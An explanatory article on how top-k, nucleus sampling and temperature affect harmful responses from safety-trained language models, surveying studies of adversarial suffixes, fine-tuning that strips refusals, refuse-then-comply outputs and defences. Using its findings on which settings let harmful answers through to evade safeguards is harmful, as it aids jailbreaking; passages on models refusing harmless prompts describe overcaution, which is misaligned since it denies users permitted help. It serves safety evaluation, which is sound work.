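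Further training can also undo the protection. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and the largest changes were in the distributions for the first tokens, where the protection lies. In a separate comparison, ordinary training on harmful examples raised the share to 88.9%, but adding a penalty that held the distributions for the first five tokens close to the originals kept it at 4.6%. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model ranks "I" and "Sure", so truncation with k = 2 may discard "Sure" before fine-tuning and keep it afterward.

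It is less certain how well this describes current models, since the original measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as the normal condition of today's models, and builds on it by training a model to write a short assessment of the request and then a token that marks its decision. With *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for models that reason at length before they answer, the difference from the base model stays high at later positions on safety prompts and low on general ones. That is evidence of a deeper change, but it doesn't establish that harmful tokens fall outside the kept set, because two distributions can differ a great deal while the same tokens remain near the top of both.

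There is also evidence that the first few words don't fully determine whether a response is a refusal. In all seven models they tested, including Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Gemma 4, Howard and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal, using only the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The tendency to refuse is thus present before the model has written anything, and it can persist when the wording changes. At a temperature of 2, 43% of Qwen2.5's sampled responses to requests it would normally refuse diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, yet about 93% of its responses on the same benchmark were still refusals. Many of the responses that departed from "I'm sorry, but I" were evidently refusals in different words.

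### Responses that refuse first and comply later

The example also assumes that everything after "I can't" is a refusal, which isn't always true. Lin and colleagues show a response to a request for a Twitter thread claiming to prove that global warming is a hoax. The response begins by declining and citing the scientific consensus, but then offers a sample of what such a thread might look like, notes that the model doesn't endorse it, and writes the thread, with numbered posts and hashtags.

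A harmful response can survive truncation because each of its tokens can be among the most probable at its step. Suppose that after a first sentence beginning "I can't", the model ends the response with probability 0.92 and continues with "However" with probability 0.08, and that everything after "However" is the harmful answer. At p = 0.95 the nucleus keeps both tokens, since 0.92 falls short of 0.95. The model opens with "I can't" with probability 0.9375 at that setting, so the chance of harm rises from zero to 0.9375 × 0.08, or 7.5%. At p = 0.90 the nucleus would drop "However" and the chance would stay at zero, but a long refusal has many later points where the model could turn to a harmful answer.

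How often a response starts by declining but still turns harmful varies widely with the model and the prompts. In a test by Qi and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses 16.4% of the time after the least effective opening refusal, while the chat version gave none.

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method that changes token probabilities at the start of a response, still produced the pattern in 31 of 250 responses. The paper calls these instances rare, although they make up about 12% of the responses. One of its two measures looks for refusal phrases and would count such a response as safe.

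*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the highest rates of harmful continuation, from a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, that researchers had deliberately trained on harmful data. They gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped these by how strongly the model initially favoured a refusal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 68 requests between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 (76.5%) led to harmful content later in the response. Between 0.3 and 0.6, nine of ten responses opened with a refusal and then turned harmful. These rates don't carry over to a chat model without such training, but they show that a model can strongly prefer a refusing first token and still produce harmful content afterwards, so a truncation setting that guarantees that first token may not prevent a harmful response.

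### When truncation discards the refusal

So far the harmful tokens have been the improbable ones, but when the model is undecided about a request, they can be the more probable ones. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the first token of the response to a borderline prompt is "Sure" with probability 0.40, "I" with 0.35 and "Sorry" with 0.25. For simplicity, suppose also that "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer and the other two always lead to a refusal.

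| Setting | Kept first tokens | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| none | "Sure", "I", "Sorry" | 40% |
| p = 0.7 | "Sure", "I" | 53% |
| k = 1 | "Sure" | 100% |

Truncation can favour a harmful response when the model's refusals are split between different openings. In this example, the model complies 40% of the time, starting with "Sure", and refuses 60% of the time, starting with "Sorry" (25%) or another token (35%). "Sure" is therefore the most probable first token, even though the model is more likely to refuse. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.7 keeps the two most probable tokens, which together reach 0.75, and discards "Sorry". Renormalisation then raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53. Top-k sampling with k = 1 picks "Sure" every time. Lowering the temperature also favours "Sure" because it is the most probable token.

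A short calculation gives the condition under which truncation at a single step raises or lowers the chance of harm. Let h be the chance without truncation, m the kept mass, h_K the chance of harm if the next token comes from the kept set and h_D the chance if it comes from the discarded tokens. Then

h = m × h_K + (1 − m) × h_D.

Truncation replaces h with h_K. Since h is a weighted average of h_K and h_D, truncation lowers the chance of harm when the discarded tokens are more likely than average to lead to harm, and raises it when they are less likely. In the first example, k = 2 discards tokens with a total probability of 0.04 at the first step. "Sure" and "Here" account for 0.038 of that, so h_D is 95% and the chance of harm falls. On the borderline prompt, p = 0.7 discards only "Sorry", so h_D is zero and the chance of harm rises.

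Which case is more common depends on the requests. For prompts that a model normally refuses, harmful responses tend to depend on rarer tokens. The tests in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) generally fit this pattern, with harmful answers becoming somewhat more frequent as p and k rose, though temperature had a larger effect. An attacker, however, writes prompts to make the compliant opening the most probable one.

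Xu and colleagues built their method on an observation about that second situation. In their example, a harmful request is followed by a string of odd text that an automated search found to make models comply. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, then gives "Sure" a dominant probability as the first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which would begin a refusal, are still among the top-ranked tokens. They conclude that an attack succeeds by making compliant tokens more probable than refusing ones, without eliminating the refusing ones. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so some chance of refusal always remains. Their more interesting claim is that refusing tokens rank high, but they support it with only this example and don't report how often it happens across prompts and models.

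Their defence provides some indirect support. They train a second copy of the model on a small set of refusals. At each of the first two steps, they go down both models' ranked token lists until at least five tokens appear on both, then shift probability within that group towards the tokens the second copy prefers. From the third token on, the original model continues alone. For Vicuna under the odd-text attack, the attack's success rate, measured by refusal phrases, fell from 100% to 4%. Since the method can only choose among tokens near the top of both lists, a refusing token must usually have been among them.

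If the refusing tokens do rank just below a dominant "Sure", top-k keeps them with their small probabilities nearly unchanged, while a nucleus discards them all once the probability of "Sure" reaches p, as happened to " can" in the first example. Nucleus truncation can therefore rule out a refusal as well as a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues saw the effect reverse again once their defence had pushed the harmful tokens down. Attack success on Vicuna then rose slightly with larger p, because the wider nucleus let those tokens back in.

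## What have tests of different top-k and nucleus settings found?

Tests of different top-k and nucleus settings have produced results that seem to conflict. In one search for any harmful response that a setting still allowed, replacing nucleus truncation with top-k raised the share of requests that led to a harmful response from 24% to more than 90%. However, studies that draw samples and count the harmful ones have mostly found that changing k or p makes little difference.

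### A search at default settings

Lin and colleagues ran their search program on 128 harmful requests from two public collections. For each request, the program had ten minutes to find a response that an automated judge labelled harmful and whose probability was above a threshold. They tested eight open models, each at its default truncation and temperature. For comparison, they sampled responses normally until one was harmful or they had processed as many tokens as the search had.

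| Model | Default truncation | Temperature | Requests with a harmful response, by search | By ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | p = 0.6 | 0.9 | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | p = 0.95, k = 64 | 1.0 | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | p = 0.9 | 0.6 | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | p = 0.95, k = 20 | 0.6 | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | p = 0.8, k = 20 | 0.7 | 16.4% | 14.1% |
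| Llama 3.1 70B | p = 0.9 | 0.6 | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | p = 0.8, k = 20 | 0.7 | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | p = 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.0% | 3.9% |

If the judge labelled it correctly, each harmful response in the table shows that truncation at that setting does not rule out harmful responses from that model to that request. Every model tested produced at least one harmful response, and for most models ordinary sampling found more than half as many as the search did.

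Vicuna had the smallest p of the eight models and by far the highest rate of harmful responses, so a small p does little to prevent them in a model that readily complies. Because each model ran at its own settings, the table can't separate the effects of the settings from those of the model's training.

These settings are typical of open models. *Mood Matters* (2026) lists p = 0.9 with a temperature of 0.6 for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, and p = 0.95 with a temperature of 0.7 for DeepSeek's models. Newer releases have similar defaults. Howard and colleagues list p = 0.95 with k = 20 for Qwen3.8-27B, and p = 0.95 with k = 64 for the Gemma 4 models.

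Lin and colleagues also tested prompts that automated attacks had reworded to make a model comply. On Llama 3.1, greedy decoding gave harmful responses to 25.0% of one set of these prompts, and the search found harmful responses to 39.1% of them. On Qwen 3 with a different attack, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%.

### Top-k compared with nucleus truncation

Lin and colleagues tested different truncation settings on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tried p at 0.8 and 0.9 and k at 5, 10 and 20, and varied the temperature between 0.6 and 1.0. Under every top-k setting, the search found a harmful response for at least 116 of the 128 requests (more than 90%). At the default, p = 0.9, it found one for 31 of them.

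The gap is surprising because top-k leaves a much larger tree to search. With k = 5, there are 5²³, or about 10¹⁶, paths of 23 tokens, far too many to check. But the program had to find only one harmful response per request, and top-k keeps unlikely openings that comply with the request, which a nucleus often discards.

However, developers seldom recommend top-k alone, and every model in the table uses a nucleus, with or without a value of k. Some software does run top-k alone. *Mood Matters* used k = 50, no nucleus and a temperature of 1 for models whose developers recommend no settings. The result of more than 90% is therefore evidence of risk in that kind of configuration. It is much weaker evidence about Gemma or Qwen at their defaults, where k only caps the size of the nucleus.

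### What the threshold measures

The search ignored responses that were too improbable. Lin and colleagues could not use one fixed cutoff, because the probability of any exact response shrinks as it gets longer. They set the threshold for a response of n tokens at

τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled response, and ε is a number the tester chooses. They estimated Lₙ from the model's answers to harmless requests. In most of their tests, ε was 10⁻⁴, which they describe as corresponding to harmful responses that may appear once in 10,000 generations.

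That description is mistaken, because the threshold is relative to the probability of a typical response, which is tiny. Suppose Lₙ is multiplied by 0.8 with each token. For a 100-token response, Lₙ is then 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A response at the threshold would appear about once in 50 trillion samples.

The chance of getting some harmful response can be much higher than that, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and their probabilities add up. It can also be very low. Suppose top-k keeps a compliant opening with a probability of one in a million, and each of the next 200 tokens is 2.4% more probable than its counterpart in a typical answer. Together, those tokens make the response about 115 times as probable as typical tokens would, enough to lift it over the threshold, but only about one sample in a million would begin that way.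 The search could therefore find a harmful response for nearly every request at k = 5 even if users almost never saw one.

Lin and colleagues varied ε for Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings. At ε = 1, a harmful response had to be at least as probable as a typical answer to a harmless request, and the search still found one for 16 of the 128 requests (12.5%). It found harmful responses for 24.2% of requests at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 31.25% at ε = 10⁻⁸.

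### Searches that ran out of time

When the program found nothing, it had either checked every path above the threshold or reached its ten-minute limit. The share of requests that timed out ranged from 41.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 69.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Combining these shares with the results in the table gives the following counts.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a harmful response | 31 | 17 |
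| Ran out of time | 89 | 53 |
| Finished without finding one | 8 | 58 |

The 8B model's tree was harder to search completely than the 70B model's. The 8B model had more tokens to choose from at each step (2.33 on average, against 1.77), and its refusals were longer (about 23 tokens, against about 12). If every step had the average number of tokens, the 8B model would have about 280 million paths of 23 tokens. The 70B model, whose search reached a depth of about 17 tokens, would have about 16,000 paths of that length. The program judged an average of about 9,700 responses per request, so it could cover much of the 70B model's tree but only a tiny fraction of the 8B model's.

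The true share for Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings is therefore between 24%, if none of the timed-out requests had a harmful response above the threshold, and 94%, if all of them did. The upper end of that range overlaps with the result for top-k. The test shows that harmful responses are much easier to find under top-k, but it doesn't establish how many more requests have one.

Even the eight finished searches don't guarantee that truncation excluded every harmful response, because the program could skip reachable responses whose probability fell below the threshold. Lin and colleagues describe their tool as a way to disprove safety, not prove it.

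### How far to trust the judge

A search that stops at the first harmful response is sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly labelled one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 9,700 harmless responses would be about 62%. The real figure is probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster on similar texts and a simple filter for refusal phrases handled many responses before the judge saw them. False alarms are still a larger concern here than in a test that judges one response per request.

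Lin and colleagues chose a judging method that had agreed well with human ratings. To score partial responses during the search, they compared several small models on Llama 2 and kept the one that made the search succeed most often, 70% of the time, against 35% for a plain word filter. These development figures are far above the 7.0% in the table, so the conditions must have differed. The success rate is also a weak reason to prefer one scorer, because a model that gave harmless text too high a score could have raised it.

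The scoring instructions require the model to judge whether the response supplies exactly what the user requested, disregarding disclaimers, but not whether the content is correct. A response with a dangerous-sounding but useless step would count, so the results measure compliance more directly than harm.

### Is safety training fitted to the default settings?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that changing the decoding settings alone made aligned open models produce many more harmful answers, and they suggested that safety training had fitted the models to their default settings. Lin and colleagues see support for this in 30 of their 128 requests, for which their search found no harmful response at Llama 3.1 8B's defaults but quickly found one when they changed the settings even slightly. They argue that developers probably use the same defaults during training and testing, so a model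 can pass every test and still be unsafe at other settings.

The 30 are presumably the requests that produced a harmful response under every alternative setting tested, since at least 85 went from no harmful response to at least one when top-k replaced the nucleus. If those settings included p = 0.8 at the default temperature of 0.6, the default settings did not block the harmful responses found there, because a nucleus at p = 0.8 keeps only tokens that the default p = 0.9 also keeps. The search may have missed those responses at the default because the tree was larger, or they may have fallen below the threshold, which changes with the settings.

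Shallow safety training, which Qi and colleagues described, would also explain why a model looks safe at its default settings. If training mostly raises the probability of opening with a refusal, a narrow nucleus keeps only that opening, and a wider setting lets others in. The model would then be less safe at wide settings whichever defaults its developers had used. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train copies of one model on responses sampled at different settings and test whether each copy is safest at its own settings.

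Some training methods hold up better when the settings change. Lin and colleagues ran their search on a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training to teach it to behave safely even when something pushes it towards harm. The search found no harmful responses at the default settings and found them for 3 of 128 requests (2.3%) at k = 5. Some failures could have been missed here too because searches didn't finish, but the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B had failed on more than 90% of requests at k = 5. The training seems to have made most harmful responses either require a token outside the top five at some step or become too improbable to pass the threshold.

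### What happens when researchers count samples

*SafeChain* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Changing p or k did not significantly affect the safety of their responses, although raising the temperature made them less safe. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 already scored only about 30% on the study's safety measure before these changes. Truncation removes improbable tokens, so it can't make a model much safer when its most probable responses are unsafe.

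In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, the researchers trained similar models to decide whether to refuse before they began to reason. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of harmful answers from 66.0% to 5.4% on one set of requests and from 64.4% to 18.8% on another. The trained models gave harmful answers somewhat more often as p and k rose.

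The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Before safety training, harmful answers were the usual response, so truncation didn't exclude them at any setting. After safety training, they were rarer and probably depended on less likely tokens, so keeping more tokens produced more harmful answers. This explanation fits the results, but the studies used different judges and settings, so they don't prove it.

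*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains more directly why some tests make decoding settings look so important. It repeated the 2023 experiment with Llama 2 models and several decoding configurations. The share of single responses that were harmful changed little between configurations, at least for the 13-billion-parameter chat model. But when a request counted as a failure if any of its repeated samples was harmful, the failure rate became very high at settings with more randomness. At those settings, more requests had some chance of a harmful answer, even though the average chance had barely changed.

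The same distinction explains much of the gap between Lin and colleagues' result for top-k and these smaller effects. Their search counts a request as a failure if any harmful response is above the threshold, while a study of single samples weights that response by its probability. Llama 3.1 8B at k = 5 could therefore fail nearly every request in a search while ordinary sampling showed almost no change from its default. The OLMo 3 model mentioned earlier gave unsafe answers at rates less than one percentage point apart under the two kinds of truncation.

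The eight models in the search all date from 2025 or earlier, and the Gemma and Qwen models among them have successors. Howard and colleagues tested some of those successors, but they used only one truncation scheme per model, the model's default except for Llama 3.1. For six Qwen and Gemma models, they took prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples per prompt at a temperature of 1. The share of these prompts that produced at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal ranged from 6.8% (Gemma 4 12B) to 17.2% (Qwen2.5 7B), and was 14.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

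Not all of those responses were harmful, partly because the prompts included harmless ones that the models had refused unnecessarily. A panel of three classifier models labeled the responses, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters on 45 of 50 responses. In the other five, the panel labeled the response a refusal and most raters did not, which suggests that the true non-refusal rates may be somewhat higher. Newer models can therefore still produce non-refusing responses under default truncation, even on prompts they refuse under greedy decoding.

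### Toxicity in models without safety training

Researchers had studied k and p in earlier models that were not trained to refuse requests. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 Large and CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, continue 5,000 ordinary creative-writing prompts. An automated tool scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxic language, such as insults and threats.

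One study reports that toxicity rose with k, but that raising p had no similar effect until p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. It concludes that the toxic tokens were mostly in the least likely 10% or 20% of the probability mass. But its toxicity figures for GPT-2 at k = 10, 20 and 40 are 0.216, 0.206 and 0.209, which show no rise. Any effect of k must therefore have appeared mainly at larger values than most developers use.

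The trend reversed with 5,000 prompts that were themselves toxic. Average toxicity was much higher, at 0.492 for k = 10, and fell slightly to 0.470 at k = 40. The prompts had made toxic words the likely continuation, so tighter truncation concentrated the probability on them. In a model that has learned to refuse, a successful attack prompt can likewise make a harmful answer the likely continuation. Toxic language is a different kind of harm from dangerous instructions, and one word can raise a toxicity score but could hardly make a response dangerous. Still, these results are direct evidence that the same change in k can have opposite effects on different prompts.

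## Does a low temperature, or temperature zero, rule out harmful responses?

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to refuse requests it usually refuses, and *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) recommends low temperatures where safety matters most. But a temperature above zero does not by itself make any response impossible. Temperature zero leaves only one possible response to each prompt, and for some prompts that response is harmful.

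### What cooling does to an unlikely token

Since a temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T, it does the same to the ratio between any two tokens:

P_T(i) / P_T(j) = (P(i) / P(j))^(1/T)

In the example distribution, "Sure" has a probability of 0.03 and "I" has 0.90, a ratio of 1/30. At T = 0.5 the ratio is 1/900, and at T = 0.2 it is (1/30)⁵, or about 4 in 100 million. A positive number raised to any power is still positive, so the ratio stays above zero at any temperature above zero. A billion samples at T = 0.2 would include about 41 responses that open with "Sure".

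Rounding can still reduce a token's probability to zero. At T = 0.03, the gap of 3.4 between the logits of "I" and "Sure" grows to about 113, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of "Sure" to zero. A compliant opening with a logit closer to the top one would keep a nonzero probability at that temperature.

Lowering the temperature also does little to prevent the later tokens of a harmful answer, because they are often the most probable once the response has begun by complying.

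### Temperature changes the nucleus but not the top-k set

Top-k keeps the same tokens at every positive temperature, but the nucleus can change. If the software applies temperature before truncation, as vLLM does and llama.cpp by default doesn't, the example distribution gives these kept sets:

| p | Temperature | Probability of "I" before truncation | Kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.90 | "I", "Sorry", "Sure" |
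| 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.927 | "I", "Sorry" |
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.994 | "I" |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | "I" |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.632 | "I", "Sorry", "Sure" |

At p = 0.97, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 is enough to remove "Sure" from the nucleus. At p = 0.90, raising the temperature to 2 brings it back, with a probability of about 12.7% after renormalisation.

Lowering the temperature T can shrink the nucleus but never enlarge it. It raises each token's probability relative to every less probable token, so for any j, the combined probability of the j most probable tokens rises or stays the same. The nucleus therefore needs no more tokens than before to reach p. Any response reachable at a low temperature is also reachable at a higher one with the same k and p, so a proof that no harmful response is reachable at T = 1 would also cover T = 0.5, but a proof for T = 0.5 would not cover T = 1.

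Howard and colleagues ran into the widening nucleus when they raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B with its default truncation, p = 0.9 and no limit on k. An automatic detector classed 70.5% of its responses as incoherent at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. They ran their tests in vLLM, which applies temperature before truncation, so at high temperatures the nucleus must include many poor tokens to reach 0.9. For their main tests, they switched this model to p-less sampling, a truncation method with no setting to choose. They kept the default truncation for their Qwen and Gemma models, which limits the choice to at most 20 or 64 tokens.

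### Cooling can make harm more likely

On the borderline prompt from earlier, the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.40, "I" with 0.35 and "Sorry" with 0.25, and only "Sure" leads to a harmful answer. Without truncation, the chance of harm changes with temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 37% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 62% |
| greedy decoding | 100% |

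Lowering the temperature makes "Sure" more likely because the model splits its refusals between two openings. As T approaches zero, the chance of harm approaches 1 if the greedy response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, provided that no two tokens tie for the highest probability.

The chance of harm can also rise and then fall as the temperature drops. Suppose a refusing "I" has a probability of 0.40, a harmful "Sure" has 0.38, and eleven other refusing openings have 0.02 each. The chance of harm is 38% at T = 1, about 47% at T = 0.5, 44% at T = 0.2, and zero under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature at first mainly reduces the probability of the rare refusals, which raises the share of "Sure". At lower temperatures, "Sure" loses probability to "I". A tester who finds no harm at T = 0 and little at T = 1 therefore can't assume that temperatures in between are as safe.

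### Cooling tokens and cooling whole responses

A setting of T = 0.5 might seem to square the probability of every whole response and renormalise, so that responses with a high overall probability gain the most. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove that it is false. Write α for 1/T, and consider all the complete responses that could follow from choosing a particular next token. Ordinary temperature adds up their probabilities and raises the total to the power α. Cooling whole responses would raise each response's probability to the power α and then add up the results:

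weight of a token under ordinary temperature = (Σ P(y))^α

weight of a token under whole-response cooling = Σ P(y)^α

Both sums run over every response y that starts with the text so far and then that token.

An example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) shows how much ordinary temperature and whole-response cooling can differ. Every response has two tokens, each either "a" or "b". The first token is "a" with probability 0.6. After "a", the next token is "a" with probability 0.9, and after "b" the two tokens are equally likely. The responses "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" therefore have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. With α = 2, ordinary temperature squares the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, and starts with "b" 30.8% of the time. Whole-response cooling squares the four response probabilities and starts with "b" only 21.3% of the time, because neither response that starts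 with "b" is very probable by itself.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same difference as a formula. Under ordinary temperature, a response y has probability

P(y)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum of all the next-token probabilities at step t, each raised to the power α. Whole-response cooling divides by one number that is the same for every response. When α is above 1, Zₜ is close to 1 at a step where the model is nearly certain and much smaller where many tokens are plausible. Ordinary temperature therefore divides by smaller numbers along uncertain paths, which gives back some of the probability that the power α took away.

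The effect of this difference on harm depends on how varied the refusals and the harmful answers are. Suppose that on the borderline prompt, "I" and "Sorry" each lead to one stock refusal, while "Sure" leads to 100 equally likely harmful answers with a probability of 0.004 each. At T = 0.5, ordinary temperature still gives a 46% chance of harm, because the probability of "Sure" at the first step includes all 100 answers. Whole-response cooling would square the 0.004 for each answer, and the chance of harm would be below 1%. If instead "Sure" led to one fixed harmful answer and each refusing opening led to ten equally likely refusals, whole-response cooling would raise the chance of harm to about 90%. Neither kind of cooling is safer on every prompt, but real refusals are often very uniform, so someone who expects whole-response cooling may overestimate how much a low temperature favours refusals.

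No ordinary sampler can apply whole-response cooling exactly, because doing so requires dividing by a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a response from a random point and accepting or rejecting the new version based on its probability. They built the method to improve answers to mathematics, science and coding questions and did not test it on harmful requests. Ordinary temperature adds almost no computation, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that it cannot account for how a token affects the likelihood of what follows. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that ordinary temperature and whole-response cooling agree only at the last token, where no later text is left to account for.

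### Refusals at different temperatures

Larsen measured the effect of temperature with both top-k and nucleus truncation switched off. The test used 876 harmful requests from two public collections, none of them reworded as attacks, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses did not all receive the same label.

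| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent but did not make the models more compliant overall. The rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some of the text at that temperature was too incoherent to count as an answer. The borderline prompt suggests another explanation. When a model's most probable response complies, raising the temperature makes refusals more likely, so compliance on those requests can fall even if every response is coherent. The labels alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

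Many of the inconsistent requests were ones where the right response is debatable. Among the 112 requests that involved copyrighted material, 89.3% had no label that covered at least 16 of the 20 responses, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen also calculated that an attacker would need a median of two attempts across the 454 combinations of model and request that had produced at least one fully compliant response. This implies that the model complied at least half the time in about half of these combinations, so the median reflects requests that the models readily answer more than rare failures on requests that they usually refuse.

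Part of the inconsistency comes from the judge. At temperature zero, Llama gave five identical responses to each of 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one of those sets. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets, or 5.8%. If that rate held across all 876 requests, the judge's inconsistency would account for about 51 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5's labels varied. The judge ran at a temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

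Howard and colleagues took prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples for each at a temperature of 1. They repeated the test at 1.5 and 2, again with truncation on. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the samples across their seven models were still refusals. The table shows how often at least one of the ten samples was a coherent response that didn't refuse.

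| Model | Truncation | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2 with a greedy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | p = 0.8, k = 20 | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | p = 0.8, k = 20 | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | p = 0.95, k = 20 | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | p = 0.95, k = 64 | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | p = 0.95, k = 64 | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | p = 0.95, k = 64 | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
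| Llama 3.1 8B | p-less | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The rates rose with temperature for every model, which seems to conflict with the falling compliance in Larsen's test. Much of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. If a model refuses a prompt under greedy decoding, raising the temperature can only make refusals less frequent. Larsen's set also included requests that the models answer at temperature zero, and for those a higher temperature can add refusals.

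On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refuses under greedy decoding, the share of samples that opened with a stock refusal fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, but the share that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. The test cut responses off at 128 tokens, so it would have missed any that refused at first and complied after that point.

The last column of the table shows the effect of a check that Howard and colleagues built into the software. The program first generates text greedily and, after each token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the program discards it and samples from the beginning at the high temperature. If the text still matches when it ends, the program returns it. The check raised the share of refusals that survived at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time on prompts that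 the model doesn't refuse.

Unusually worded refusals explain much of the remaining gap. The check failed to recognise 20.3% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, most of which began by deflecting the request instead of declining it outright. About a fifth of the samples that the program then drew for those prompts were not refusals.

### Temperature zero leaves one response

Greedy decoding keeps one token at every step, so each prompt has only one reachable response, and the probability of harm, Q(H), is either 0 or 1. A tester can establish an exclusion guarantee for a prompt by generating the response once and judging it, without searching a tree of possible responses. The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy and on the software producing the same response every time.

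A harmless response at temperature zero does not rule out harmful responses to other prompts. A user who rewords the request gets a different response, which may be harmful. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's greedy (temperature-zero) responses were harmful for a quarter of one set of attack prompts.

Greedy decoding also fails on many harmful requests that have not been reworded as attacks. Howard and colleagues gave their seven models 1,000 such prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Under greedy decoding, the models refused between 73.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 88.3% (Qwen3.8-27B) of them. Sampling at T = 2 instead lowered the refusal rates by 1.2 to 9.6 percentage points, though part of the largest drop came from incoherent text. So for most of the models, lowering the temperature from 2 to zero raised the refusal rate by only a few points, and greedy decoding still left 12%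 to 26% of the prompts unrefused. Some of those responses may have been harmless, since a response can avoid refusing without supplying what the user asked for.

The greedy check has the same limit, because it preserves only the refusals that greedy decoding already gives. Howard and colleagues describe its protection as empirical, not formally guaranteed. They also compared it on Llama 3.1 with SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues' method of shifting the probabilities of the first two tokens towards refusal. At T = 2, SafeDecoding refused 93.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, while the greedy check refused 75.7%. But on JailbreakBench, another public test set, SafeDecoding answered only 33.9% of the harmless prompts, while the greedy check answered 86.4%.

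### Why temperature zero still varies

In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same response to the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

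The same prompt can get slightly different logits when a server is busy than when it is quiet. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. A common explanation for the variation is that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the main cause, since a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice produces exactly the same output.

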